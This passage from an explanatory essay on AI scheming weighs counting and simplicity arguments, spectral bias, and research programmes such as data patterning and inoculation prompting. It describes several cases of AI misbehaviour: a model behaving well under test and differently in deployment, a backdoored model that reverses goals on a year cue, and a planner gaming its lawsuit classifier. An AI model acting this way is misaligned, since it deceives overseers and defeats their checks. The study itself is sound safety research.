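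They also doubt that a system has a separate goal that we could count. In their view, a goal is a way of summarising behaviour, so predictions should start from the behaviour in the training data. They give the example of a hospital planner that generates many treatment plans and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a lawsuit. Searching through more plans would lead it to plans that exploit the classifier's mistakes, such as cleaning the operating room forever and never operating, rather than make it scheme to prevent lawsuits.

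Belrose and Pope put the probability that scheming arises spontaneously at 0.1% or less. That is at least 250 times lower than Carlsmith's figure, although the two estimates don't cover exactly the same systems. The overfitting example is a strong objection to counting every possibility equally, but weaker evidence that systems learn the intended goal. The CoinRun agent, for example, played new levels well but pursued the wrong goal.

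### What the count should measure

Defenders of the counting argument reply that it should count the programs or weight settings that produce each function, because simple functions have more of them. Suppose every program is 30 bits long. A rule that needs only 10 bits leaves 20 free, so about a million programs compute it. A function that memorises the data might need 28 bits, so only four programs compute it. A thousand such functions would have 4,000 programs between them, so counting programs favours the simple rule by about 262 to 1, even though the memorising functions outnumber it 1,000 to 1.

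This reply also answers a second parody by Belrose and Pope, in which overfitting is simpler because a network can give the same answer to every input outside its training set. Such a network would still have to store the 992 training answers, which would take about 14,000 bits if they followed no pattern, far more than a short program for addition needs.

Steven Byrnes, commenting on Belrose and Pope's essay, argues that counting and simplicity arguments are two forms of the same argument. A program that specifies "pursue some goal" and leaves the goal to chance is shorter than one that specifies "be helpful", and it covers many more goals. He adds that this matters only if a system is capable enough to scheme for any of those goals. If scheming is unrealistic for other reasons, he agrees that counting goals provides negligible evidence.

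Another commenter asks what the counting adds once we weight the possibilities. If a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, almost every possible value for its bias is wrong, but we can still be confident that the true value is near 0.6. The commenter points out that countless strange rules would also have fitted the CoinRun levels where the coin was moved, but training didn't find any of them.

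*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) gives the general form of a counting argument: if there are many more Xs than Ys, we should expect an X "absent any strong reason to expect Ys". An inductive bias towards Ys would be such a reason, so the argument requires some view of what the inductive bias is.

Which measure of simplicity to use is still an open question. The *Solomonoff prior* is one candidate. It favours short programs, regardless of how long they take to run. It is a poor match for ordinary networks, which have a fixed number of weights and do a fixed amount of computation on each pass. Belrose says she doesn't mean this prior when she talks about simplicity, and that she is studying in what sense networks favour simple functions.

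A more relevant measure would be the share of weight space that computes each function, which the volume experiments estimated for small networks. Applying it to goals would require identifying which weight settings produce a scheming model.

### Is a sudden change of behaviour a high-frequency function?

Belrose and Pope also offer a positive reason to expect no scheming. Spectral bias makes networks favour *low-frequency* functions, which vary slowly with their inputs. A schemer has to change its behaviour dramatically when subtle cues show that it is no longer under test, so this bias should make training less likely to produce one.

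But a single sudden change isn't mainly a high-frequency pattern. Suppose we arrange situations along a line, and behaviour is +1 on one half and −1 on the other. If we repeat this pattern, we can write it as a sum of waves:

$$\frac{4}{\pi}\left(\sin x+\frac{\sin 3x}{3}+\frac{\sin 5x}{5}+\dots\right)$$

The slowest wave accounts for 81% of the variance and the first three for 93%. The faster waves mainly sharpen the edge. If all the training inputs lie well to one side of the edge and the deployment inputs well to the other, the change between them can be gradual. A bias towards low frequencies would disfavour a system that switched back and forth many times much more strongly than one that switched once.

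The argument therefore depends on how close the test inputs are to the real ones, and it isn't obvious how to measure that distance for a language model. "Is 91 prime?" and "Is 97 prime?" differ by one digit but have opposite answers. One frequency in the modular addition network that Nanda and colleagues studied was k = 52, which turns the angle by about 166° from each number to the next. That frequency looks very high when the numbers are in order, but in the arrangement the network learned, addition is a smooth rotation.

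For a language model, smoothness in the internal representation is probably more relevant than smoothness in the text. If the model clearly represents whether it is under test, a small change in wording can cause a large internal change, and it may be easy to learn to behave differently when tested and when not. The *Terminator* model from the previous section reversed its goals when the prompt gave a different year. This shows that such a switch is possible, but not that training generally favours one.

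The bias could still matter when a system has only weak or ambiguous evidence that it is being tested. Carlsmith also expects scheming to take the most computation in those cases, because the system has to check carefully for traps.

Belrose and Pope also suggest that networks behave like collections of shallower networks, which would struggle with the long chains of reasoning that scheming requires. This argument is weaker for models that write out their reasoning, because they can spread a long chain over many passes through the network.

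### Studying how data shape internal structure

Two research programmes aim to replace these arguments with measurements. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) proposes studying how patterns in the data shape the loss landscape, how the landscape shapes a network's internal structure, and how that structure determines its behaviour on new inputs. Fine-tuning and training on human feedback mostly work by changing the data, so they affect the internal structure only indirectly.

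Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues worry mainly that even perfect data may not be enough to make a model learn the intended behaviour. That behaviour might be the unique best fit to the training data but need a complicated solution, while a simpler, misaligned solution fits slightly worse. In that case, the free-energy formula from the section on linear regression implies that a Bayesian learner prefers the simpler solution until it has seen enough examples. They think human values may create this situation because they include so many exceptions and fine distinctions. Methods that compress a finished model, such as removing some of its weights, could worsen the problem by giving up more accuracy for simplicity.

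They cite the regression transformers as evidence that gradient descent can behave similarly. However, the simpler solution in that experiment, ridge regression, worked better on new tasks. The formula explains why training might favour a simpler solution, but not why that solution would be the misaligned one. Carlsmith's point about pointers also applies, because a model that already understands human values may need few extra weights to pursue them.

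Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues propose giving interpretability a mathematical basis, so that researchers could connect a network's internal structure to its behaviour on new inputs. They also propose *patterning*, which would let developers predict which structures a change to the data will produce. They expect reinforcement learning to be harder, because an agent's actions affect the data it learns from.

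Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues compare the current situation in AI with the early steam engine, which engineers built by trial and error. As steam pressures rose, accidents led to government investigations, and safety came to require a theory of heat. The analogy gives a reason to look for a theory but doesn't show that one is within reach. They accept that the level of understanding needed for safety may be unattainable.

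Researchers can estimate the local learning coefficient for a real network, unlike a count of goals. But the coefficient describes only the area around one solution, so researchers would need to have both an aligned solution and a misaligned one before they could compare them.

### Studying which policy a language model learns

Daniel Tan, who led the work on inoculation prompting, proposes studying behaviour more directly. He asks which policy a language model learns by default when several would achieve a similar training loss, and what changes the outcome. His experiments train a model on a narrow task and test it for a broad trait, as in his standard example, emergent misalignment. Researchers can repeat an experiment with one change, such as filtering the pretraining data, training the model to have a particular character or adding an inoculation prompt.

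He also wants to know when a learned policy resists further training and when a model learns a general policy rather than a specific one. Developers may want some behaviours to spread and others to stay narrow. The long-term aim is to steer models towards what their developers intend and away from policies such as scheming.

One reader of the proposal doubted that research on inductive bias could help with this, because it usually deals with much lower-level properties than scheming. Tan agrees, so he tries to avoid the term "inductive bias". He thinks a theory of traits like scheming should be consistent with what researchers know about simpler cases, but has to go well beyond it.

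The bracket experiment supports this doubt, because the effect of weight decay depended on the number of layers. If a general preference for small weights can't predict how a small network treats brackets, it is unlikely on its own to predict whether a large model will scheme. Low-level reasoning can still be useful, as in the gradient explanation of inoculation prompting.

Scheming is particularly hard to detect with behavioural experiments, because a capable schemer would try to behave well on any test it recognised. Tan's approach can measure traits that a model shows openly, but detecting a hidden goal might require evidence from inside the network. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues hope to make the network's internals easier to interpret.
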